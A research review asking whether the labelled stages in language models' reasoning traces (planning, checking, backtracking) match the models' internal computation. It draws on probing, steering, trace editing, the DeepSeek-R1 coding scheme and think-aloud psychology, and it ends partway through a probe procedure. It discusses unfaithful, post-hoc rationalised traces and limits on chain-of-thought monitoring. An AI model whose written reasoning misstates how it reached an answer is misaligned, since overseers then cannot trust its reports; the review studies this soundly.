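# Do the coded stages of a visible reasoning trace reflect what the model is computing?

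## What is a reasoning trace, and what could it tell us about the model?

A reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought, is the text that a large language model writes between a question and its final answer. Developers train reasoning models to produce this text by default, and these models can write pages of it even for simple problems. Much of it resembles a person's scratch work, with a plan, some arithmetic, a "wait" and a second attempt. Researchers study traces with coding schemes, which are sets of labels and rules for sorting sentences into stages such as planning, computing, checking and backtracking. These labels describe the text but may not describe what the model is computing, because the model might write a sentence that reads as a check without doing any checking internally.

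### How a model writes a trace

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the loop that turns these predictions into text. The software picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that ends the response. The same loop produces both the trace and the final answer.

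Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as a formula. If S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means "append", then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ).

Each run of the model receives everything written so far and adds one token. A number in the second line of a trace is therefore part of the input to every later run, just as if the user had typed it.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers, from a dozen to a hundred or so. The model first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer then updates that list. The list that the model holds at one layer for one token is a hidden state, or activation. Layers exchange information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified version of it:

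aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i.

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j from the layer below, and the weight αᵢⱼ represents how relevant token j is to token i. The model computes the weights from the vectors. Because the sum stops at i, later tokens don't affect the result. Real models compute many such sums in parallel in each layer and pass the result through a small network. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into probabilities for the next one. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only this latest position has access to the whole input. This makes it a natural place to look for anything that depends on the full question.

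Information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress that a result reached in a late layer can get to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token. This limits how many dependent steps, each using the result of the one before, the model can take without writing anything. For a model with L layers, vectors of length D and a text of T tokens, the limit grows as L(log T + log D). For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the upper bound at 11,662 elementary operations in a row when the text has its maximum length. Many operations can run in parallel within that depth, so the model can still do a lot of computation without writing anything. But if a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps,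 the model has to write some intermediate results into the trace.

This account holds for standard transformers. Some proposed designs pass hidden states directly from one run to the next, so the written tokens would no longer be a bottleneck. For that reason, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that developers track and report this depth. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist, who said after concerns about the architecture of the company's Astra model that the computational depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

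### Part of the computation and an apparent report on it

The model uses its trace as working material, and to a reader the trace looks like an account of how the model got to its answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to people thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. But a text that helps to produce an answer does not necessarily explain it.

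Levy and colleagues argue against that inference with an analogy. Someone is solving a problem on a whiteboard, but their memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add only one word to the board each time. They need the board because nothing else survives the reset. But the board omits any mental arithmetic they did between resets, and the words may be private abbreviations that an onlooker misreads. The Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, give a more exact example. A program that computes each number from the ones before it needs the first five to get 42, but those five don't explain how it got there, and several different algorithms would leave the same list. A program could also add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten when reading it back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and it would work just as well. This shows only that a written number could stand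 for something other than its usual value. Models learned their use of words from human text, which gives some reason to expect that a model usually uses "14" in a trace as 14.

Levy and colleagues also call the written tokens the sole carrier of information between runs. This is right in that the model could rebuild all its hidden states from the text alone, though in practice software stores some of them to save time. But the model may use information that the trace doesn't put into words. The hidden states over the last token of the question may already encode an answer, and every later token can draw on them through attention. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which likens the trace to working memory, likewise cautions that although some reasoning has to appear in the text on hard tasks, other relevant reasoning may not.

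A trace is faithful to the degree that it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) uses an earlier wording, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Barez, Wu and colleagues use a stricter definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They require that the stated steps be sound, that the answer causally depend on them, and that they disclose all the relevant causes, though not every internal operation. The soundness requirement is debatable, since a trace might accurately describe a bad method, but it is useful to distinguish soundness from accuracy of description. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) distinguishes whether a final answer is correct from whether the trace is a valid derivation of it. Even a valid derivation may not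 be the route the model took. For example, if a model guessed the right answer and then copied out a textbook proof, the trace would be valid but unfaithful.

In post-hoc rationalisation, the model reaches an answer in some other way and then writes reasons for it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines it by that order of events, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that the model determines before the trace a pre-committed answer. The reasons written afterwards might still happen to match what the network did. But if the text had no part in producing the answer, there is little reason to assume that it describes how the model reached it.

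Knowing how developers train a model does not tell us which sentences in its trace match the processes they seem to describe. Models first learn to predict human writing, from which they pick up the form of worked solutions, including hesitations and corrections. Developers then train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, and the reward typically depends only on the final answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, emphasise that this does not guarantee a correct trace, and they warn against reading words like "hmm" or "aha" as a person would mean them. The warning is fair, but if real checking leads to more correct answers, the same reward will favour real checking.

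### One multiplication, two possible computations

In this invented example, a user asks for 47 × 36 and the model writes the trace below. The right-hand column shows how a coder might label it.

| Line | Text of the trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I can split 36 into 30 and 6. | Planning |
| 2 | 47 × 30 = 1,410. | Computing |
| 3 | 47 × 6 = 272. | Computing |
| 4 | Wait, 40 × 6 = 240 and 7 × 6 = 42, so that should be 282. | Backtracking |
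| 5 | 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. | Computing |
| 6 | Check: 50 × 36 = 1,800, minus 3 × 36 = 108, gives 1,692. | Checking |

One model could produce this text by doing the calculation the text describes. When it finishes reading the question, its hidden states contain the two factors but not their product. It calculates 1,410 while writing line 2, then makes an error in line 3. A second calculation of 47 × 6 gives a different result, so the model writes line 4. In line 5, attention brings the two partial products together, and the layers add them. In line 6, the model calculates the answer again by another method, and if the results had differed, it would have gone back over the earlier steps.

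Another model could produce the same tokens even though it had the product before it began writing. It may have memorised 47 × 36 in training, or its layers may have calculated the result in parallel as it read the question. Barez and colleagues describe how recall and calculation might happen at the same time for simple arithmetic like this. The hidden states at the last token of the question then already encode 1,692. The model still writes a worked solution because worked solutions usually follow such questions in its training text. The slip in line 3 can be an accident of sampling, since the software sometimes picks a less probable token. The model doesn't need to subtract 108 from 1,800 in line 6, because it can copy 1,692 from the line above.

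Mixed cases are just as conceivable. A model might compute the partial products as written, then copy the result of its "check" rather than compute it. A coder who sees only the text would correctly give all these models the same labels, because the labels are based on the text.

### Four claims about a labelled step

When someone says that a model "checks its work" in line 6, they could mean four different things. Some are stronger claims than others about what happens inside the model.

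The weakest claim, which might be called the pattern claim, is that sentences like line 6 recur in traces and coders can recognise them. Testing it requires clear rules, enough traces, coders who agree when they work separately, and the actual text of the traces. Some providers show users a summary of a hidden trace, and a recurring stage in a summary may come from the summariser. Kambhampati and colleagues contrast OpenAI's o1, which came with such summaries, with DeepSeek's R1, which exposes the full text. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) says of its own labels that "the classification describes what the trace displays", and this limit applies even to a raw trace. Both of the models above satisfy the pattern claim.

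The stronger representation claim is that hidden states, the numbers inside the model, differ systematically between the labelled types, such as "checking" and "computing" sentences. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers train it on some traces and test it on others. They can also look for an early answer by testing whether a probe recovers 1,692 from the hidden states at the end of the question.

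A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the model's hidden states. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, treats such results as suggestive until an intervention confirms them, because information can be readable without the model using it. A probe for stages might also separate the labels by wording and position alone, since hidden states carry information about both. Line 6, for example, contains the word "check" and is near the end of the trace. The representation claim becomes interesting when the difference persists between sentences with similar wording and positions.

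In steering, researchers change the model's hidden states instead of only reading them. They add or subtract a chosen direction while the model is writing and see how its behaviour changes. One common way to find a direction is to take the average hidden state over one set of examples and subtract the average over a contrasting set. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a different concept. If adding a "backtracking" direction makes the model write "wait" more often, the direction influences the text. But the model might write "wait" and then repeat its earlier calculation without examining anything.

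The influence claim is that the step affects the answer, meaning that the model might have answered differently if line 6 or line 2 had been missing or different. Only a comparison with altered traces can support this. In one such comparison, called forced answering, researchers cut the trace off at some point and make the model answer immediately. By repeating this at many points, they can estimate commitment, the point after which the eventual answer no longer changes. If the model answers 1,692 after line 1, it did not need the remaining lines for that answer. This does not quite prove that the model had already computed the product, since being made to answer may have triggered a calculation that it would otherwise have spread over the following lines.

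Researchers can also edit the trace, for example by replacing 1,410 in line 2 with 1,510, and have the model continue. A model that relies on the written partial products should then arrive at 1,792, while one that relies on a product it has already computed can still answer 1,692. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) suggests comparing a direct answer with the answers that follow four traces for the same question: the model's own, a correct one supplied from outside, a minimally corrupted one, and an irrelevant one of equal length. The irrelevant trace is included because extra tokens give the model extra runs in which to compute, whatever the tokens mean. Barez and colleagues mention a weakness of editing, which is that the model might never have written the edited sentence itself and may behave unusually when it reads it.

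Resampling reduces that difficulty. Researchers return to a chosen point in the trace, let the model generate the rest many times, and record how the answers and the later steps vary. They can estimate what line 4 contributes by comparing continuations that keep it with ones where the model wrote something else there. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) lists resampling as the method for measuring the influence of single steps. It also lists truncation, inserted mistakes and filler text as tests of whether an answer depends on the trace at all.

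Evidence that a step influenced the answer does not establish how it did so. Line 6 might raise the chance of a correct answer because it involves a real comparison, because it repeats 1,692 shortly before the model has to answer, or because it provides more runs. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish a causal trace, whose steps contribute to the answer, from a faithful one. A real check that finds no error may also leave the answer unchanged, so a step's lack of measurable influence does not prove that the process named by its label failed to occur. The four claims assert progressively more about the model, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false.

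The strongest claim is the process claim, that the model carried out the process the label names at that point in the trace. This could be false even if the labelled sentences are of a recognisable type, have distinct hidden states and change the answer, because a habit of restating the result in a certain format would have all of those properties. To support the process claim, researchers first have to define the process. For checking, a reasonable minimum is that the model obtains a second result, compares it with the earlier one, and continues differently depending on whether they agree. Researchers can test for this by changing line 5 to read 1,702. A model that checks should still get 1,692 in line 6 and then correct itself, whereas a model that copies will write 1,702 again. Better evidence would come from locating the comparison in the hidden states and showing that disturbing it there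 removes the correction.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a word such as "aha" cannot mark a sudden change of internal state, because the model's next run differs from the previous one only in having that word added to its input. This counts against the idea that the word records a lasting change separate from the text, but it does not rule out a change just before the word. The model produced the "Wait" that opens line 4 from the hidden states over line 3. Those states may have encoded that 272 is wrong, but they could equally have encoded that 272 conflicts with a product already available to the model, or only that worked solutions often contain a correction at about this point. Any of these would give "Wait" a high probability, and the label "backtracking" would apply in each case.

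## How are traces coded into stages, and what does the coding establish?

Researchers who code traces are mainly testing the pattern claim, that recognisable types of passage recur. They often start from an account of how people solve problems, adapt it to a model's text, and have a language model label more traces than people could read. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for R1, the first highly capable reasoning model released with both full traces and public weights.

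### The DeepSeek-R1 scheme

R1 puts line breaks in its traces, but the breaks don't consistently fall between steps. Marjanović and colleagues therefore read traces by hand and looked for recurring patterns, with the stages of human problem solving as a guide. They settled on four stages:

- **Problem definition.** The trace restates the task and usually ends by naming what the answer has to be ("I need to find ...").
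- **Bloom cycle.** This is the first attempt at a solution. The trace breaks the problem into parts and reaches an interim answer.
- **Reconstruction cycles.** Each one reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often after "Wait" or "Alternatively", and may end in a new interim answer. A trace can have none or dozens.
- **Final decision.** The trace expresses confidence and gives the answer.

They also distinguish three types of reconstruction. A re-bloom is a long cycle that takes a new approach and follows it through to an answer. Rumination is a short cycle that goes back over something examined earlier in the trace. An abandonment starts a new approach but drops it before reaching a result.

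All three occur in R1's trace for a seating problem, which asks how many ways eight people can sit round a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas must sit together. In the bloom cycle, R1 treats the three as a block and gets 5! × 3! = 720, which is correct. Cycle 2 is a re-bloom, in which R1 fixes Pierre's seat, puts the other two on either side of him and gets 240. This misses the arrangements with Pierre at one end of the block. Cycle 13 returns to 240, which is rumination. In cycle 18, R1 begins a formula and abandons it. Cycle 20 is another re-bloom, in which R1 gets 480.

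To apply the scheme more widely, Marjanović and colleagues took 400 traces, 100 from each of four tasks: maths problems, questions with a passage that might be wrong or irrelevant, sentences that people find hard to parse, and requests for harmful information. OpenAI's GPT-4o inserted the labels, using a prompt with the rules and three traces that people had already coded, at least one from the same task. The researchers then inspected the results by hand. They give no agreement score in their description of this procedure, so it's hard to know how often a second coder would have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

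Part of the consistent structure that Marjanović and colleagues report in R1's traces comes from the rules in the prompt. These allow exactly one problem definition, one bloom cycle and one final decision per trace, and the bloom cycle must contain an answer. A coder who follows these rules will find the same outline in almost any text where a question is restated, answered and then reconsidered. But the rules don't determine how long each stage is or how many cycles there are, and the scheme doesn't suit every model equally well. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, had a similar process to R1's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss had a very different one.

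### The robe problem, line by line

One of their examples comes from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. The table below shows R1's trace tagged according to the rules in the tagging prompt.

| Passage | Content of the trace | Stage | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
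| 1 | Repeats the question and adds "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems" | Problem definition | No work towards a solution yet |
| 2 | Lists the two fibres and says that it needs the total | Problem definition | Names the required answer |
| 3 | Asks what "half that much" refers to, and decides on the blue fibre | Bloom | Starts to break the problem up |
| 4 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 bolt of white fibre | Bloom | Solves one part |
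| 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 bolts | Bloom | First interim answer |
| 6 | "Wait", then the same reading of "that much", the same sum, and "That seems straightforward" | Reconstruction 1 | Reconsiders, then expresses confidence |
| 7 | "But, hold on", then a search for another reading, which finds none; total 3 | Reconstruction 2 | Reconsiders again |
| 8 | "Alternatively", white might be half of the total; rejects this because of the sentence structure; total 3 | Reconstruction 3 | Raises a different reading |
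| 9 | "I think I'm confident now"; the answer is 3 | Final decision | States confidence and the answer |

Marjanović and colleagues use this trace to illustrate rumination, since it keeps returning to the meaning of "half that much". The term fits passages 6 and 7 well. Passage 8 is less clear, because it introduces a new reading and immediately drops it, which also fits their definition of abandonment. If white fibre were half of the total, the robe would take 2 bolts of each and the answer would be 4, but the trace never includes this calculation. None of the three reconstruction cycles contains a calculation that could have given anything other than 3, so "reconstruction" here describes a change of topic in the text more than a second attempt at the problem. R1 may still have evaluated the alternative internally while it wrote passage 8, but the coding can't show whether it did.

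### What the stage lengths show

Problem definition and the final decision were each about the same length across the four tasks, and most of the difference in trace length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle was typically the longest, and later cycles tended to be shorter. A longer cycle appeared roughly every five cycles, although Marjanović and colleagues stress that this varied a lot between questions and was not regular. The task with supplied passages was the exception, because R1 often gave a quick first answer and then spent a long time on what the user could have meant by a wrong or irrelevant passage.

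They measured rumination separately, by computer. One measure is the share of five-word sequences in a trace that repeat. The other is the variety of its vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w) / log₂ N.

Here p(w) is the share of the text made up of the word w, and N is the number of words. H is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the trace repeats a single word throughout. On harder maths problems, traces repeated more sequences and had less varied vocabulary. But both measures are based on wording, and a long text about one problem will reuse phrases even if every step is new, so length could explain some of this trend. Marjanović and colleagues report that rumination did not follow overall length across the four tasks, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

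R1's traces express confidence in almost every cycle, but Marjanović and colleagues advise against reading this as a sign that the model keeps track of how well it is doing. When people monitor their own progress, their confidence helps them decide whether to change the plan. R1 often expresses confidence in a conclusion and then immediately re-examines it, as when "That seems straightforward" leads directly to "But, hold on" in the robe trace. The researchers conclude that this pattern "does not indicate faithful process monitoring". This is a sensible caution about the sentences, but R1 could still have an internal estimate of its confidence that these phrases don't express.

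They are less careful in their introduction, which describes the stages as structures in "the model's internal reasoning process". That goes well beyond what they coded. They also speculate that the cycles work like self-consistency sampling, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. This claim would need evidence from interventions. A later section covers whether this kind of reconsideration changes answers.

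### Schemes with other units and other labels

Several groups have borrowed a scheme from mathematics education, Alan Schoenfeld's episode theory. Schoenfeld developed it in the 1980s from hundreds of hours of recordings of people talking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar maths problems. He divided their work into episodes called Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. A seventh, Monitor, came later.

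In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these seven labels to single sentences from R1's solutions to SAT questions. A sentence often fit two labels at once, for example when the model planned how to verify a result. So they first coded each paragraph as general solving, exploring or verifying, and then coded the sentences inside it. Two of the authors tested a draft guidebook on five solutions each and revised it. Three trained annotators then coded the rest, bringing the total to 38 problems and 3,087 sentences.

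Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, extended the method to 15 models and 410,991 sentences, using GPT-5 to code them. They dropped the paragraph level and added an eighth label, Answer. Across the reasoning models, reading, analysis and planning were most frequent early in the trace, implementation peaked in the middle, and verification increased towards the end. Most of the text from models without reasoning training was implementation.

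This progression is better evidence for a pattern than the fixed outline in the R1 scheme, because the rules let any label occur anywhere. Li, Fan and colleagues also point out that each label has its own vocabulary, with words such as "maybe" and "suspect" in Explore sentences. They take this as a sign that the labels capture meaningful differences in behaviour and not just superficial variation. That inference is weak because GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the words, using a guidebook that described what each type of sentence looks like. The labels would therefore have different vocabularies even if the variation were superficial. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relies on wording explicitly, splitting traces at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" before labelling the pieces.

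Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, code each trace as a whole. They used GPT-4o to mark each of nine behaviours as present or absent in 15,282 traces from 15 models. The behaviours include planning, self-correction, hypothesis testing, uncertainty acknowledgment and confidence calibration (expressing certainty that fits the strength of the reasoning). They explain in a footnote that they define their categories by their visible role in traces "rather than claiming correspondence to specific internal cognitive mechanisms".

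The robe trace shows how much the choice of scheme matters. In the R1 scheme, it has three reconstruction cycles. In Schoenfeld's terms, the first cycle would split into a Monitor sentence ("Wait"), probably some Verify sentences about the wording, and perhaps an Implement sentence for the repeated sum. Under the definitions that Nyandwi and colleagues use, the trace would count as acknowledging uncertainty and testing hypotheses, but not as self-correction, because it contains no revisions. All of these descriptions can be right, so a researcher needs evidence from outside the text to say that one of them follows the stages of the computation.

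The definitions of some labels include a claim about the model's processes. Zhang and colleagues define backtracking as a response to failure, in which the model gives up a branch and resumes from an earlier decision. Nyandwi and colleagues include post-hoc rationalisation in a separate list of failures, but a judge who reads only the text can't observe whether the answer came before the reasons. At most, the judge can spot arguments that look written to fit a conclusion.

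Nyandwi and colleagues' judge also saw the correct answer, which may have affected its labels. They define Behavioral Lift as the accuracy of traces that show a behaviour minus the accuracy of traces that don't. For text-only models, confidence calibration had a lift of almost 80 percentage points, since 99.6% of calibrated traces were correct and only 20.0% of the others. A judge that knows an answer is wrong may be quicker to call a confident trace overconfident, which would inflate this figure. They counter that the calibration label was rare among lucky guesses, where the answer was right but the reasoning was poor. This is some evidence against the bias, but the same judge decided which answers were lucky guesses. They don't treat lift as a causal measure, since a behaviour may be common when the model is already on the right track.

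### Agreement between coders

Before anyone asks what a label means, coders should be able to apply it in the same way. Researchers measure this as inter-annotator agreement. The share of items on which two coders agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if two coders assigned labels at random, with each coder using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

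Suppose two coders each read 100 sentences and decide whether each one is "checking". The table gives invented results for two sets of traces.

| | Checking is rare | Checking is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "checking" | 5 | 45 |
| Only the first coder does | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder does | 5 | 5 |
| Neither does | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
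| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first set, each coder uses the label for 10% of the sentences. By chance, they would both apply "checking" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both leave it off 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. The coders agree on 90 sentences in both sets, but in the first they disagree about most of the sentences that either one labeled "checking".

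The published scores show the same effect. Nyandwi and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three other models as judges and found average agreement of 83.7% to 88.8%, but kappas of only 0.46 to 0.56. Kappa was higher for some behaviours, such as self-correction (0.53 to 0.82). In a manual check of six behaviours in 120 traces, kappa was 0.90. That check covered fewer and clearer labels, and people may agree with an existing label more readily than they would choose the same label themselves.

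The Schoenfeld schemes have higher agreement scores. In the study by Li, Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with human labels on 86% of sentences (kappa 0.83). In the earlier study by Li, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels on 80.5% of test sentences (kappa 0.76). However, GPT-4.1's errors were concentrated in Verify, the label that matters most here. About a third of the sentences it labelled Verify had a different human label, usually Analyze or Implement, according to the study's table of errors. An automatic count of "checking" in these traces would therefore include many sentences that people read as ordinary analysis or calculation.

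High agreement between coders shows that the rules and the text are enough to determine the label. Without that reliability, the label would be a poor basis for further claims. But agreement doesn't show that the label names an internal process. In the multiplication example from the first section, coders would agree equally about the "Check" line whichever of the two models wrote it. If both coders are language models, their agreement could also partly reflect a shared mistake, because they may have learned the same habits from similar training text. A later section covers whether labels match hidden states.

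### Think-aloud reports in psychology

Psychologists faced a similar question about people. Schoenfeld's recordings were think-aloud protocols, and the best-known defence of such data is Ericsson and Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). Since the rise of behaviourism, many psychologists had dismissed what people say about their thinking as introspection. Ericsson and Simon argued that verbal reports are data like reaction times or eye movements, as long as the researcher has a theory of how people produce them. They compared this to weighing an object, which requires at least a basic theory of the scales.

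In their theory, the information a person is attending to is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items at a time. People who think aloud put some of those items into words. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head might mention 315, the product of 7 and 45, because they have to hold it in mind. They can't report how they know that 3 + 4 = 7, since the answer comes straight from long-term memory with no intermediate steps. With practice, longer procedures also become automatic and drop out of the reports.

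This theory implies several conditions for good reports. People should speak while they work, or immediately afterwards. They should report only what they are already attending to, because a request for reasons or explanations makes them infer things that were never in short-term memory. They should describe their work on the particular problem, not how they generally solve such problems. And the researcher shouldn't suggest the answer, because a person who mentions a subgoal unprompted gives better evidence of having used it than one who says "yes" when asked.

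When experiments met these conditions, speech and behaviour matched closely. In one card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Even so, Ericsson and Simon did not assume that a report accurately reflects the internal structure of a process. They wanted researchers to model the process that would generate the words, and then test the model against other behaviour. They also accepted that reports are incomplete, and quoted an older remark that a protocol is reliable only for what it contains.

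The main case against verbal reports came from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which argued that people often can't tell what influenced their judgements and, when asked, answer with plausible theories about causes. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

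In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, where the expected answer was "Tide". On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that the brand was well known or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

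Ericsson and Simon replied that most of the studies in the review did not meet their conditions. Researchers had asked people why they did something, often after a delay, or had asked them to compare themselves with people they had never seen, who were in a different version of the experiment. This explains many of the errors, but Maier asked his question immediately, so the explanation for his subjects has to be that the hint's influence never reached short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon also admitted that nobody had measured what people in such studies were attending to.

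The two sides disagree less than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which brings this debate to language models, similarly holds that people may be able to report information in their thinking without having access to the processes behind it.

### Which conditions carry over to a model

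The condition on timing applies well to traces. A model writes its trace before the answer, so forgetting can't affect it as it affects reports made after the fact. Coders also don't need to ask the model leading questions. The warning about omissions applies too, since a model can do some of its work within a single run without writing about it.

Ericsson and Simon could treat speech as evidence because the central part of their theory explained where the words come from, namely a small store of items that the person is attending to. Nobody has an equivalent theory of when a word written by a language model names the information the model is using at that moment.

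According to Ericsson and Simon, thinking aloud may slow people down a little but doesn't change the course of their thinking. A model's trace, by contrast, can be part of its computation, so a written "315" is in that respect more like the item in a person's short-term memory than the person's report of it.

Nisbett and Wilson's evidence is most relevant to sentences in a trace that give reasons, such as "I chose B because ...". Barez and colleagues use it as a warning about such explanations, but acknowledge that the analogy between models and people is speculative. The evidence is less relevant to a line like "2 + 1 = 3", which states an intermediate result and makes no claim about causes.

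The requirement to compare reports with other behaviour carries over best to models, because a researcher can run a model on the same question thousands of times, edit a step of its reasoning or record its hidden states. Coding human speech used to be the slow part of such comparisons. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame this labour for the method's decline, and they automated transcription and coding for 640 people who played an arithmetic game. It is now practical to apply the same coding scheme to people and models.

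Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, applied 28 labels to 1,346 human think-aloud traces and about 192,000 traces from 18 models. Nearly every type of step in the human traces also occurred in the models' traces. But when people got a problem wrong, their traces became incoherent and contained more remarks about what they did and didn't know, whereas models' incorrect traces stayed highly coherent. The labels also predicted correctness better in people than in models. So even if a label applies to similar sentences in both, it may not indicate the same thing about how the solution is going.

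### How training shapes the form of R1's traces

Human-sounding traces call for caution partly because developers select and edit the text from which models learn to write them. Marjanović and colleagues describe one example, the training of R1. DeepSeek first made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a base model that had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before the answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. During training, its responses got longer and it began to reconsider earlier steps, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

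R1-Zero is the best evidence that models don't merely copy phrases like "wait" from curated examples of reasoning, because it produced them without being trained on any such examples. Its base model could still have learned them from ordinary human writing.

R1's training was more complicated. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning, including some R1-Zero traces that it filtered and had human annotators correct. It trained the base model on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. The resulting model generated about 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek filtered extensively. DeepSeek then went back to the original base model, trained it on these examples and 200,000 others, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 therefore learned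 its way of reasoning from the earlier models' edited text, rather than inheriting their weights.

For this reason, Marjanović and colleagues caution that R1's human-like patterns may come largely from the choice of data, and that R1 may not have rediscovered human ways of reasoning. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, studying R1's traces would be like studying think-aloud recordings of people who had practised on thousands of edited transcripts. Some of R1's phrases make little sense as reports of its own situation. Its trace from one failed attempt at a competition problem includes "After struggling for hours", although a model normally produces even a very long trace in minutes.

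Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Both started from the same base and had received only supervised training on examples, with no reinforcement learning yet. The version trained on reasoning examples corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, and the version trained on ordinary instructions did so in 1.0%. They note that this doesn't isolate the effect of any single training stage, but it does show that the difference can appear without rewards for correct answers at the supervised stage.

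In the other comparison, Li, Fan and colleagues coded traces from R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate it. Sentences labeled Verify made up 10.2% of R1's text and 11.4% of the smaller model's, and the shares of the other labels were also similar. A model can evidently learn to produce the stages in similar proportions by training on another model's traces. It might also learn some of the underlying procedures this way, but similar proportions are not enough to show that it has.

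## Is the answer fixed before the trace begins?

If a model already has its answer when it starts writing, the stages in its trace can't be how it reached that answer. At most, they could repeat the work or justify the result. Researchers have looked for such an early answer by training probes on the hidden states at the last token before the trace. They have also steered models to see whether the answer changes.

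### Reading a "yes" or a "no" before the first word

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses a simple version of the method. The researchers tested five instruction-tuned models, which follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the trace. The probe works as follows:

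1. The model answers 500 training questions, writing a trace each time. The researchers sort the questions by its final answer. They randomise whether "yes" is option A or option B, so that the groups reflect the meaning of the answer and not its letter.
2. For each question, they record the hidden state at the colon in one layer. They average these states over the "yes" group to get μ(yes), and over the "no" group to get μ(no).
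3. They subtract one average from the other: w = μ(yes) − μ(no). The result is a direction that leads from the average "no" state to the average "yes" state.
4. For each of 500 new questions, they compute the cosine similarity between its hidden state x and the direction w, which is (x · w) / (|x| |w|). This is 1 if x points the same way as w, 0 if the two are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. A higher score counts as a stronger prediction of "yes".

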